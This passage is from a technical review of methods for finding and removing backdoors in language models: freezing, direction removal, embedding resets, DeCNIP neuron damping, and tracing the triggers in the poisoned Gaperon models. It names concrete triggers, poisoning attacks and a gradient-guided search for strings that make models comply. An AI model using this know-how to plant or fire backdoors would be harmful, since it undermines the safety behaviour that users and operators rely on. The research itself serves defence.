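Lamparth and Reuel propose freezing modules as a defence for people who fine-tune on data they cannot check. Freezing the embedding table and the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 during the poisoned fine-tuning held the ASR to 0.10 without increasing the loss. Freezing a single MLP did nearly as well, and the choice of layer made little difference. The ASR was 0.14 with the MLP of layer 2 or 13 frozen and 0.12 with that of layer 16 or 22 frozen. Ablating the MLPs of layers 13, 16 and 22 had shown no significant effect, so the ablation scores did not indicate which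 module to freeze. Lamparth and Reuel's explanation is that freezing changes the course of training, so the backdoor can form elsewhere. Any restriction might also slow the learning of a backdoor that was already weak. They caution that the findings may not extend to stronger attacks or larger models.

### Removing a single direction from many layers

A more recent edit removes much less from each module and works on much stronger backdoors. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, assume that the defender knows the trigger. At each layer they take the mean residual-stream vector over responses to triggered prompts and subtract the mean for ordinary prompts. They then remove the part that lies along the ordinary mean and scale the rest to length 1. If the result is b and a module's output matrix is W, the edit

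W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

stops the module from writing anything along b and changes nothing else.

This simple version made the models less safe, because b overlaps with directions that the models use to refuse harmful requests. In one backdoored Gemma-3-4B, it raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate a four-dimensional refusal space, take u as the part of b outside it, and use

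W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

The product bᵀu equals ‖u‖², so the output along b is still zero, while the output within the refusal space stays the same. This edit is applied to the attention and MLP blocks of layers 12 to 34 in turn, with a small correction after each layer. On the same Gemma model, the rise in harmful answers shrank to 6 points.

Across six attacks, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B, while capability scores fell by less than 1% on average. The hardest backdoor to remove was one that made the model refuse harmless requests. Its ASR was still up to 15.5% after the edit, because the edit protects the directions that such a backdoor uses.

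An edit can interrupt a backdoor well after the point where the model recognises the trigger. Lamparth and Reuel's ablations pointed to early MLPs, but here an edit that started at layer 12 was enough. Editing layers 1 to 22 instead eliminated what was left of one backdoor, but raised the loss of capability from 0.2% to 3.5%.

### Finding trigger tokens by how their embeddings move

The embedding table is the only part of a transformer in which each token has its own weights. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor by changing the embedding of a single word, with almost no loss of accuracy. Restoring that word's original embedding would remove such a backdoor completely.

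Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, extended the idea to backdoors that come from poisoned data. Their method, BTU, is for a defender who trains a classifier on data that may be poisoned, without knowing the trigger or which texts contain it. It relies on the fact that a model learns the link between trigger and label faster than the real task, so training moves the trigger's embedding further than others. In a test with rare-word triggers, the trigger rows moved almost 0.1 further than ordinary rows when only the embedding table could change. When all the weights could change, the gap was about 0.01. BTU therefore trains the table alone, in three rounds:

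1. Train only the embedding table of the full model and flag the tokens whose rows moved furthest.
2. Take out the transformer layers, leaving the table and the classifier, and repeat.
3. Delete the tokens flagged in round 2 from the data and repeat round 2, so that less obvious trigger tokens can stand out.

The number of tokens flagged per round is unclear because the threshold, 0.05, is a percentage in the description but a fraction in the pseudocode. For BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the percentage would give 15 flagged tokens and the fraction 1,526.

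BTU resets individual coordinates of suspicious rows. It calculates the average distance moved by all rows in the vocabulary. If a coordinate of a suspicious row changed by at least that much, BTU replaces it with the same coordinate of the padding token, a meaningless filler that makes texts equally long. It leaves the other coordinates unchanged to preserve what the model knows about the word. BTU then briefly trains the model on clean data.

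The table gives the ASR in percent for BERT, before and after BTU. SST-2 contains film reviews, OLID contains offensive and harmless posts, and AG News contains headlines on four subjects.

| Trigger | SST-2 | OLID | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100 → 6.0 | 100 → 4.0 | 100 → 0.8 |
| Phrase ("I watched a 3D movie") | 100 → 5.5 | 100 → 5.2 | 100 → 1.6 |
| Bible style | 54.7 → 6.8 | 52.3 → 5.3 | 73.7 → 11.5 |
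| Sentence structure | 90.5 → 24.4 | 97.6 → 12.8 | 100 → 37.4 |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points. BTU also worked when only 0.7% of the training texts were poisoned, reducing the ASR of the phrase attack from 92.4% to 7.4%. Results varied on other models. After BTU, the phrase attack's ASR was 5.2% in Llama-2-7B but 25.8% in GPT-2. BTU was not always the best defence. On AG News, a method that clusters the training texts and discards suspicious ones reduced the sentence-structure attack's ASR to 3.9%, although it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

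### Why undoing the change is not enough

Another repair is to restore a suspicious row to its value before fine-tuning. *Fine-mixing* (2022) does this and also blends the suspect model's other weights with pretrained ones. Adding restoration to the blending lowered the ASR of two word-trigger attacks from 17% to 14% and from 33% to 23%. Jiang and colleagues tested restoration in place of their own reset, which copies in the padding values. Against the phrase trigger, restoration left an ASR of 99.9%, compared with about 5% for the reset.

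The trigger's embedding is thus a good detector, but the changes to it during training did not cause the backdoor. The phrase consists of common words, and the later layers had apparently learned to recognise their ordinary embeddings. Padding values work because they keep those embeddings from reaching the later layers, much as deleting the words from the input would. If this explanation is right, the rest of the backdoor is still in the model.

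Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found the same gap in small language models. He kept the embedding table fixed during fine-tuning, so the trigger's row did not change and a defender comparing rows would have found nothing. Changes to the early layers' weights still revealed a trigger token, but restoring all of those weights left an ASR of 97%. Removing the recovered token's direction from the early layers worked better, with an average ASR of 14% over 17 models. Removing a random token's direction also lowered the ASR, to 65%, so part of the effect is general damage. In a comparison on six models, deleting the recovered token from the prompt left an average ASR of 5%, against 10% for the edit, whose one advantage is that it is stored in the weights and so is kept when the model is copied.

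Deleting weights worked far less well than editing embeddings in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. They edited BERT's first five layers one at a time, zeroing every weight that had changed more than that layer's average. With the rare-word backdoor, accuracy on a two-class task fell to between 51% and 68%, but the ASR was as high as 91%. They conclude that changes in these layers have little to do with the backdoor. The results don't establish this, because the model was close to guessing and zeroing a weight also destroys what it encoded before fine-tuning.

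### Triggers with no row to reset

The three edits make different assumptions about where the trigger can be caught.

| Edit | Assumed location | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank substitutes | A few MLPs, and a few directions in their outputs | Inputs that contain the trigger |
| NEEDLE | One direction in each of many layers | The trigger |
| BTU | The embedding rows of certain tokens | The poisoned training data and some clean data |

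BTU's assumption is the most restrictive. A writing style or sentence structure has no embedding row, so BTU can only reset words that tend to accompany it. The sentence-structure attack often begins a text with "when" or "if". Resetting such words weakens the backdoor, but the structure can be present without them, which may be why this attack kept the highest ASR on all three datasets. Faulty paraphrases may also explain some of the remaining successes, as in the head-pruning tests. The side effects could be worse outside classification, because a chat model needs to read "if" correctly to follow instructions, while a classifier can judge a film review without doing so.

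Editing later layers avoids this problem in principle, because by then the model has combined the tokens into a representation of the style or structure. Damping individual neurons, as DeCNIP does, also avoids it in principle. But Lamparth and Reuel tested only fixed words and phrases, as did Kim and colleagues.

A trigger that is a topic is even harder to remove by resetting embeddings. If the trigger is any mention of a politician, the defender would have to make his name unreadable to the model in every text, and a description of him without the name could still activate the backdoor. Other politicians' names also activated the Biden backdoor in ToxScreen, and resetting the embeddings for Biden's name would not change the embeddings for theirs.

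## DeCNIP: damping the neurons that change under a trigger in chat models

DeCNIP, the defence by Li and colleagues, edits individual rows of weights inside the MLPs of chat models. It targets backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. It searches for a string that has the same effect as the unknown trigger, compares activations with and without that string, and shrinks the weights of the units that changed most.

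Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on five chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with four attacks on each. BadEdit and JailbreakEdit change the weights directly, and their triggers are a made-up word and a pair of letters, respectively. VPI fine-tunes the model on poisoned examples, with a phrase that mentions an AI company as the trigger. SleeperAgent trains the model to misbehave after a statement of the current year. Some results tables list BadNet, a data-poisoning attack, in place of BadEdit, so it is unclear which of the two they ran.

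### Searching for a stand-in trigger

The search relies on a pattern in the activations of backdoored models. In layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, harmful prompts produce similar activations with and without the trigger, and both are far from those of benign prompts. By layers 11 and 21, the activations for triggered prompts have moved towards the benign ones. In layer 31, they are more similar to those for benign prompts than to those for harmful prompts without the trigger. Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger works by making the model process a harmful request as though it were harmless.

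They therefore look for a string m that makes the model's output on harmful prompts resemble its output on benign ones. The loss is

F(m) = Σ CrossEntropy(output for m + harmful prompt, output for benign prompt)

where cross-entropy measures how poorly one probability distribution matches another. The search works by gradient-guided token substitution:

1. Place three neutral tokens in front of each harmful prompt.
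2. At each of the three positions, use the gradient of F to shortlist replacement tokens, and keep those that lower the loss.
3. Make a batch of copies of the string, replace one randomly chosen token in each copy with one from its shortlist, and keep the copy with the lowest loss.
4. Test this string on 50 harmful prompts, save it if it succeeds often enough, and repeat from step 2.

The search found one to three strings for each backdoored model. They look like random scraps of code and text and don't resemble the planted triggers. On the test prompts, they worked about as well as the planted triggers. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the average ASRs were 80.3% and 82.4%.

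Part of this similarity comes from how Li and colleagues set up the search. They save a string only if its success rate exceeds 90% of the planted trigger's rate. A defender who doesn't know the planted trigger can't calculate that threshold, so the experiment uses information that the method is supposed to do without.

The loss also contains nothing specific to the backdoor, so the search can find strings that would make any model comply, as Hughes and colleagues' searches did. In Gemma-2-9B with the SleeperAgent backdoor, the planted trigger worked on 36.9% of prompts but one stand-in worked on 56.7%, so the stand-in probably exploits some weakness besides the backdoor. Li and colleagues list stand-ins only for backdoored models, so it is unclear how well the search would have worked on clean copies.

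A stand-in might still activate the backdoor without resembling the trigger, because these triggers don't have to be exact. In a test with 50 prompts on Llama-2-7B, the full made-up word succeeded 35 times and its last three letters 16 times. The full statement of the year succeeded 33 times and the number alone 27 times. The backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B were more selective, with the made-up word succeeding 25 times and its last three letters only three times.

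### The two selection rules

To score the units, DeCNIP runs the model on 100 benign requests, 50 harmful requests, and the same harmful requests with the stand-ins in front. It averages each unit's activation over each set. It then takes the mean of the benign and harmful averages as a baseline, A_normal, and compares this with the triggered average, A_trig.

The first rule selects over-activated units, which meet all four of these conditions:

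A_normal > 0, A_trig > 0, A_trig − A_normal > η, (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

The threshold η sets the smallest absolute change that counts, and λ sets the smallest relative change. The second rule selects sign-flipping units, for which

A_normal × A_trig < 0 and |A_trig − A_normal| > η

Li and colleagues apply both rules to the matrix of read vectors, p, and to the matrix that produces the block's output. They apply only the first rule to the matrix of gate vectors, g, because an activation function follows it and removes most negative values. Silu, for instance, never goes below about −0.28.

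The thresholds for Llama-2-7B are η = 1 and λ = 0.25. With these values, the rules treat four invented units as follows.

| A_normal | A_trig | Change | Relative change | Gate matrix | Other two matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.2 | +1.2 | +60% | selected | selected |
| 6.0 | 7.2 | +1.2 | +20% | not selected | not selected |
| −0.4 | 0.8 | +1.2 | sign flips | not selected | selected |
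| 3.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −83% | not selected | not selected |

The second unit changes as much as the first, but the change is small relative to its usual activity. The relative threshold rules out units whose large activations vary somewhat on any input.

The fourth unit changes most, but neither rule selects it, because the first selects only increases and the second only changes of sign. Missing decreases could matter for these attacks. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) shows that jailbreak prompts, which trick a model into answering harmful requests, reduce activity along the direction the model uses to refuse. If a backdoor works similarly, some of the most important changes will be decreases. Even if DeCNIP found a unit that the trigger had silenced, damping that unit would not restore refusal. DeCNIP would have to find whatever suppresses the unit.

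The rules also depend on an arbitrary choice of sign. Reversing the signs of both a neuron's read vector p and its output vector u leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it can change whether the rules select the neuron. If the trigger moves p·x from −2 to −4, neither rule selects the neuron. After the reversal, p·x moves from 2 to 4, and the first rule selects it. The absolute threshold has the same scale problem described earlier for activation differences.

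Li and colleagues chose different thresholds for each model, with η between 1 and 1.5 and λ at 0.25 or 0.5, to keep the share of selected units within a range they considered reasonable. The small number of damped units therefore partly reflects this choice and doesn't measure how many units the backdoor occupies.

### What damping does in each matrix

DeCNIP damps every selected unit by the same factor α. It works forward from the first layer, measuring each layer after damping the earlier ones, so it doesn't damp a unit whose response disappears once the earlier layers have been repaired.

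Li and colleagues call all the selected units neurons, but the word has a different meaning in each matrix:

- In the gate matrix, a unit is the gate of one MLP neuron. Its activation is silu(g·x), and damping shrinks g.
- In the read matrix, a unit is the value p·x of one MLP neuron, and damping shrinks p.
- In the output matrix, a unit is one coordinate of the vector that the whole block adds to the residual stream. Damping weakens what every MLP neuron in the layer writes to that coordinate.

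The algorithm may therefore select an MLP neuron's gate without its read vector, or the reverse. The units it selects in the output matrix are not MLP neurons. The reported share of damped units ranges from 0.04% to 0.13%, depending on the model and attack, and averages slightly under 0.1%. If the count covers all three matrices, Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.05 million units, so the 0.08% damped for one of its backdoors is about 840 units.

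Because of the shape of silu, damping a gate can make the neuron add more to the residual stream on text where the gate was almost closed. With α = 0.1, a gate where g·x is 3 falls from 2.86 to 0.17, as intended. But where g·x is −10, damping changes it to −1, and the gate's value goes from −0.0005 to −0.27. The edit therefore weakens the neuron where it was active and also makes it less selective, which could harm ordinary behaviour if it affects many neurons.

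In a separate test, Li and colleagues left each of the three matrices undamped in turn to see how much it contributes. The table gives the ASR in percent for the made-up-word backdoor.

| Model | All three damped | Without read | Without gate | Without output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.14 | 7.08 | 8.81 | 9.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 11.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
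| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.39 | 1.53 | 0.69 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

They argue that changing all three together is crucial, but the differences are mostly small. Without a defence, this backdoor had an ASR of 35% in Gemma and over 70% in the other models, so changing any two of the matrices is enough to remove most of its effect. Leaving out the output matrix made the largest difference in every model. Even so, damping only the gates and read vectors reduced the ASR in Llama-3.1 from 82.8% to 11.1%, which is reasonable evidence that changes to MLP neurons can disrupt the attack by themselves.

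### Results on six models

The main test used 712 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. An answer counted as a successful attack only if one classifier labeled it unsafe and another labeled it as following the harmful instruction. This avoids counting evasive answers as successes.

The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over the four attacks. "Generic pruning" is a compression method for language models that was not designed to remove backdoors, and "fine-tuning" is further training on examples of safe behaviour.

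| Model | No defence | Generic pruning | Fine-tuning | DeCNIP, stand-in triggers | DeCNIP, planted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.36 | 20.93 | 54.06 | 9.39 | 10.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.08 | 37.02 | 52.67 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.01 | 25.56 | 2.05 | 4.43 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.92 | 32.50 | 1.22 | 0.39 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55 | 33.27 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Mean | 65.18 | 29.86 | 22.61 | 2.90 | 2.52 |

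DeCNIP reduced the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 65.18% to 2.90% across models, and from 56.53% to 7.33% on Llama-2-70B. The average of 0.01% given for Qwen3 must be a mistake, because the results for the four individual attacks average 2.08%. Recalculating every model's average from the individual attacks gives an overall mean of about 3.4%, which does not change the conclusion.

Fine-tuning's results varied widely around their mean: it left both of the smaller Llama models with an ASR above 50%, but brought the other three models down to about 3% or less. On Gemma-2, it did better than DeCNIP if we use DeCNIP's result for stand-in triggers. But the baselines were presumably tested with the planted triggers, since the ASR with no defence matches the figure for those. The last column would then be the fairer comparison, and there DeCNIP does better on Gemma-2, while fine-tuning does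 slightly better on Qwen2.5.

However, fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 74.8% to 0.4%, whereas DeCNIP left it at 73.4%. Fine-tuning did much less damage to Qwen3, whose HumanEval score fell from 80.8% to 73.2%. PURE and gradient-based head pruning, both developed for BERT-type classifiers, left mean ASRs of about 32% and 31%. They also roughly halved the models' scores on MT-Bench, where another language model grades conversations on a ten-point scale.

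Li and colleagues say that DeCNIP preserves about 97% of the models' performance, which matches the average over HumanEval, MT-Bench and a set of everyday requests. Scores on everyday requests barely changed, but Llama-3.1's MT-Bench score fell by about 8%, from 7.89 to 7.24.

Li and colleagues want the repaired model to keep refusing harmful requests that contain no trigger, but they don't report the ASR on those requests before or after the repair. It is therefore unclear how much of the original ASR came from the trigger and whether the repaired model still refuses those requests.

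Li and colleagues also searched for triggers and scored neurons with harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, the same collection they had used to plant some of the backdoors. The final test used other collections. A real defender wouldn't know which harmful prompts the attacker had used, and units that respond strongly on the attacker's kind of prompt might be harder to find with different ones.

### A baseline that mixes harmful and benign prompts

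The low ASRs do not show that DeCNIP selects units because of their response to the trigger. All the triggered prompts are harmful, but half of the baseline prompts are benign, so a unit that responds to harmful content can appear to respond to the trigger.

The next table applies the published algorithm to four invented units, with η = 1 and λ = 0.25. Li and colleagues do not report activations for individual units.

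| Unit | Benign | Harmful | Harmful with trigger | A_normal | Change measured by DeCNIP | Actual effect of trigger | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | +2 | 0 | yes |
| Q | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | +2 | +4 | yes |
| R | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 | +2 | no |
| S | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 | −1.8 | −3.8 | no |

The trigger changes Q from its value on harmful prompts to its value on benign prompts. It has no effect on P, yet the algorithm gives P and Q the same score. The trigger also raises R considerably, but the algorithm does not select R because R's baseline includes its high activity on benign prompts. S behaves like a detector of harmful requests that the trigger turns off.

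More generally, if the trigger has no effect on a unit that averages b on benign prompts and h on harmful prompts, the measured change is (h − b)/2. With these thresholds and positive averages, the algorithm selects the unit whenever h exceeds both b + 2 and 5b/3.

Units like P are probably common in early layers. Li and colleagues' plots of layer 1 show harmful prompts with and without the trigger close together and benign prompts far away, so any unit that passes the thresholds there may be responding mainly to the subject of the request. In later layers, the harmful prompts with the trigger move towards the benign ones, so units that pass are more likely to be responding to the trigger.

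This is partly a mismatch between the algorithm and its stated purpose. Li and colleagues define a backdoor critical neuron as one whose activation on triggered prompts differs from its activation on both harmful and benign prompts. P does not meet that definition, and comparing the triggered prompts with each of the other two sets separately would exclude it. Comparing only harmful prompts with and without the trigger would exclude P and include R, but it might also include units that respond to any unusual string of tokens.

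A defender with a clean copy of the model can remove the effect of the prompt by comparing the two models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) runs the same triggered prompts through a backdoored model and its clean original, then ranks sparse-autoencoder features by their average difference between the two. A feature that responds equally to harmful content in both models scores zero, however strong its response.

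In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues tested these features by pushing the residual stream along or against each one's direction. Suppressing one of them reduced the ASR of a jailbreak backdoor by 98%, and amplifying it produced the attacker's behaviour on 44% of trigger-free prompts. Suppressing the same feature also reduced the ASR by 79% on a backdoor that they had not used to choose the features, which makes the model give unsafe advice when the prompt mentions a certain country.

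The result was weaker for a sentiment backdoor planted with BadEdit, where the most effective of the five features reduced ASR by 42%, compared with 96% for one planted by fine-tuning. A method that works on fine-tuned backdoors may therefore not work as well on edited ones, which bears on DeCNIP's claim to handle edited weights. The comparison between models will also pick up features involved in any compliance or refusal, because on a triggered prompt the backdoored model is about to comply and the clean one is about to refuse.

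### Damped units that the model needs

Li and colleagues varied the damping factor α for the VPI backdoor in three models, which gives evidence about what the selected units do. An α of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and an α of 0 removes the units. The values in the table are percentages.

| α | Llama-3.1: ASR | Llama-3.1: HumanEval | Qwen3: ASR | Qwen3: HumanEval | Gemma-2: ASR | Gemma-2: HumanEval |
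|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 4.17 | 1.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 4.51 | 2.36 | 1.34 | 4.72 | 12.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 47.92 | 4.72 | 79.34 | 4.75 | 57.36 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 48.52 | 41.67 | 79.51 | 8.61 | 59.05 |
| 0.5 | 15.28 | 48.76 | 68.47 | 80.24 | 15.00 | 59.17 |
| 1 | 86.53 | 48.90 | 78.47 | 80.98 | 26.53 | 60.37 |

Li and colleagues list α as 0.01 in their table of settings but give 0.1 as the default in the text. The main results must come from 0.1, because their HumanEval score for Llama-3.1 with this backdoor, 47.92%, is identical to the score at 0.1. With the table's value of 0.01, the model could hardly write a working program.

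Removing about 0.1% of the units left the models unable to program, so some of the selected units must also be important for ordinary tasks. Damping works because a tenth of the normal weight is apparently enough for those tasks but too little for the attack. The range of α that works can be narrow. In Qwen3, raising α from 0.1 to 0.25 brought the ASR back up to 42%, while lowering it to 0.01 reduced the HumanEval score from 79% to 1%.

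Other work confirms that a model can depend on a very small set of neurons. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a short text and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed the neurons one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, zeroing five neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11 to about 1.5 million. The damage came suddenly. When a 70-billion-parameter model was asked for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was still 46% after two neurons had been zeroed, but almost zero after the third.

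Most of these neurons were in the MLP blocks' output matrices, one of the three places where DeCNIP selects units. The ranking method is also similar to DeCNIP's, since both pick out neurons whose activations change a lot when the input changes. The neurons that changed most under noise were the ones the model needed most, even though noise contains no trigger. DeCNIP's relative threshold should exclude some of these neurons, but the results for α = 0 suggest that it doesn't exclude them all.

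Sparing the largest weights may not protect the indispensable units. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that setting a few known weights to zero raised OLMo-1B's perplexity by a factor of 3,663, but removing weights chosen by size alone from five other models had no measurable effect. A defender would have to test the selected units on ordinary tasks, as Li and colleagues do when they vary α.

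### Transfer from stand-in triggers to planted ones

DeCNIP also works on the planted triggers, with a mean ASR of 2.52%, which is the strongest result in its favour. It scored the units with stand-in strings that look nothing like those triggers, so it can't have succeeded merely by damping units that recognise the stand-ins' tokens.

This depends on how one reads the experiment. Li and colleagues describe the two DeCNIP columns as results "on" the detected triggers and the original planted ones, which could mean that they scored the units again with the planted triggers. But they report only one set of utility scores for each model, so they more likely made one repair and tested it with both kinds of trigger.

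On that reading, the stand-ins and the planted triggers rely on at least some of the same units to produce a harmful answer. Those units probably come after the point where the model recognises a particular string. The result doesn't show whether they belong to the backdoor or to a general route to compliance that any successful jailbreak uses. If the route is general, DeCNIP would be closer to a defence against jailbreaks than to a way of locating backdoors. That could still be useful to a defender, provided the model doesn't start refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, which the three utility tests don't specifically measure.

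Retraining experiments also suggest that different backdoors share components. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in the same model, each with its own trigger of three rare words. They trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, training it to ignore the trigger for German, or either of the two that change letter case, also disabled the trigger for French. The same amount of training on text with no triggers left all the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect.

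Bouger and colleagues also compared how each round of retraining changed the activations of the model's heads and MLPs. When the changes resembled those from directly removing a particular backdoor, that backdoor's ASR was usually low. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the remaining ASR and the distance between the two sets of changes averaged 0.93. They propose that defenders plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of also disabling an attacker's. DeCNIP uses its stand-ins for a similar purpose.

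The sharing was limited, since two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. All eight triggers also had the same form, so the model may have learned to ignore any sequence of three rare words. DeCNIP's stand-ins differ more from the planted triggers, so its transfer is harder to explain this way. But all four of its attacks aim to make the model answer harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't establish that the repair would transfer to a backdoor that switches languages or inserts a fixed sentence.

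Li and colleagues do not report the controls needed to separate the possible explanations, such as damping an equal number of randomly chosen units. Generic pruning can't replace that control because it removes different weights, in different numbers, for a different purpose. Random units would still be an easy comparison to beat, since removing random neurons usually changed almost nothing in Ali and colleagues' experiments. A better control would match the random units to the selected ones by layer, matrix and typical activation.

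A more demanding control would replace the triggered prompts in DeCNIP's selection with plain harmful prompts, without the stand-ins. The algorithm would then select only units like P, which distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. If damping those units also reduced the planted triggers' ASR to a few percent, the response to the trigger would have contributed little to the repair. Damping the same units in a clean model and testing it with ordinary jailbreak strings would show whether the units are specific to the backdoor or involved in compliance generally.

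## Gaperon: tracing a language-switching trigger through heads and layers

Li and colleagues measured which units changed under a trigger but did not trace how those changes led to a harmful answer. Researchers at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, have traced how a trigger changes the output of the Gaperon models, which they built and poisoned themselves.

The developers trained each model on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and released the weights, training data and code. Besides the Latin phrase that switches English text to French, the models have a second trigger, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", that switches it to German. According to *Gaperon*, the German trigger works on 89.6% of test documents in the smallest model, 98.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model (8B) and 99.0% in the 24-billion-parameter model (24B). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests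 AI systems, supplied the poisoned text. Souly and colleagues also used an English-to-German switch in some of their experiments, because an analyst can measure it in a model without fine-tuning.

The models are convenient to study because an analyst knows the trigger and doesn't need a judge to evaluate the output. The logit difference between French and English words reflects even slight shifts, so units with small effects can be scored too. Kulumba and colleagues add that training a model to produce harmful output can degrade its behaviour when the trigger is absent. Gaperon is also a useful test of the concentration hypothesis because its triggers did not come from late fine-tuning.

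### Heads that the trigger shares with ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching to score the attention heads in all three sizes of Gaperon (they call the smallest 1B) in two ways. One score measures a head's part in the trigger's effect, and the other its part in ordinary language choice. For the language score, the clean run has French text followed by a French continuation, and the corrupted run has English text followed by a French continuation. A head scores highly if inserting its activation from the clean run into the corrupted one greatly changes the prediction of that continuation. They also calculated this score for German, Italian and Spanish. The models have no trigger for Italian or Spanish, so those two languages serve as a control.

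They then took the ten highest-scoring heads on each list and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The index between trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads, or 3/17) to 0.43 (six shared heads, or 6/14). An appendix gives the upper end as 0.66, which would be eight shared heads. Gaperon-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average.

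Some overlap was expected because the triggered model has to produce French. But in the 8B model, any two of the four languages shared five to eight of their top ten heads, and the control languages, Italian and Spanish, relied on much the same heads as French and German. These heads therefore seem to carry the choice of output language in general. French overlapped least with the others, possibly because the models saw so much French in training that some heads specialised in it.

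Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over components the model already uses to set its output language, rather than forming its own circuit. A defender who pruned the ten strongest trigger heads would also remove three to six of the ten heads most important for writing in the target language. The damage would probably extend to languages the attacker never targeted. The shared heads help cause the behaviour but are not specific to the trigger, so they are not detectors.

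These scores come from inserting activations, not from removing heads, so the damage from pruning is still a prediction. The overlap ranges from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads are missing from the language list. Pruning only those heads might weaken the switch with less damage. However, the cut-off at ten is arbitrary, and a head ranked eleventh for French may still matter to it.

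### Combining nine tokens into one signal

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through Gaperon-8B layer by layer, using 100 English prompts with the trigger added. For the corrupted runs, they replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise and averaged over five draws. They number the layers from 0 to 31.

To find which layers combine the nine trigger tokens at the last position, Kulumba and colleagues restored that position's residual-stream vector in one layer at a time and measured how much of the preference for French recovered. Recovery followed an S-shaped curve across the layers and rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5, which suggests that the model combines the tokens in layers 3 to 7. When they restored all nine trigger positions instead, recovery was about 100% from layer 0, so the information was in the model from the start, but at separate positions.

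Lasnier and colleagues place this step slightly earlier, in the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the 8B model's depth, or roughly its first four layers. In the deeper 24B model, it happens within the first four to seven layers. The one exception is the German trigger in the smallest model, where the signal first forms at an earlier token and moves to the last one around layer 12.

Kulumba and colleagues then patched the 128 attention heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time. No head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. Pruning any single head would therefore probably weaken the switch very little, and the scores have no obvious cut-off between the heads that matter and the rest.

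But the scores may be too low, because replacing the trigger with noise can stop later heads from using a signal that the patch has restored. This distortion was greatest in the early layers, and Kulumba and colleagues did not repeat the single-head test using common English words instead of noise. The test also left out the later layers, but in Lasnier and colleagues' scores for the same model, the strongest trigger heads were mostly in the top third of the network.

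### Word order and scrambled tokens

The table shows how often each order of the three Latin words caused the switch.

| Order of the words | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat (original) | 98.9 |
| Nocturnus Magnificat Aurorum | 96.2 |
| Magnificat Nocturnus Aurorum | 96.4 |
| Aurorum Magnificat Nocturnus | 96.4 |
| Aurorum Nocturnus Magnificat | 96.6 |
| Magnificat Aurorum Nocturnus (reversed) | 69.8 |

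The median logit difference was −0.5 with the nine tokens shuffled across word boundaries, compared with +5.5 for the real trigger and −0.7 for no trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues propose that early heads first combine the tokens within each word, which requires the tokens to be in the right order. Other heads then add the three words together at the last position, where word order matters little because a sum is the same in any order. This does not explain why completely reversing the words caused a drop of almost 30 points. They guess that reversal may put the words at positions that conflict with what later heads have learned. Whatever the mechanism, a defender who filtered out only the exact phrase would leave the attacker several other orders that work nearly as well. But an auditor searching for an unknown trigger would not have to find its words in the right order.

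The shuffled tokens also served as a control for the patching experiments. Kulumba and colleagues had to measure this control in raw logit differences instead of recovery percentages. With shuffled tokens, the clean and corrupted runs gave almost the same result (−0.76 and −1.01 in the MLP experiment), so a shift of just 0.1 would have counted as a 40% recovery. Patching activations from the shuffled runs had no systematic effect at any layer, and all 128 early heads scored close to zero. The scores for the real trigger therefore reflect the arrangement of its tokens, not just the presence of rare Latin fragments.

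### A signal that language probes miss

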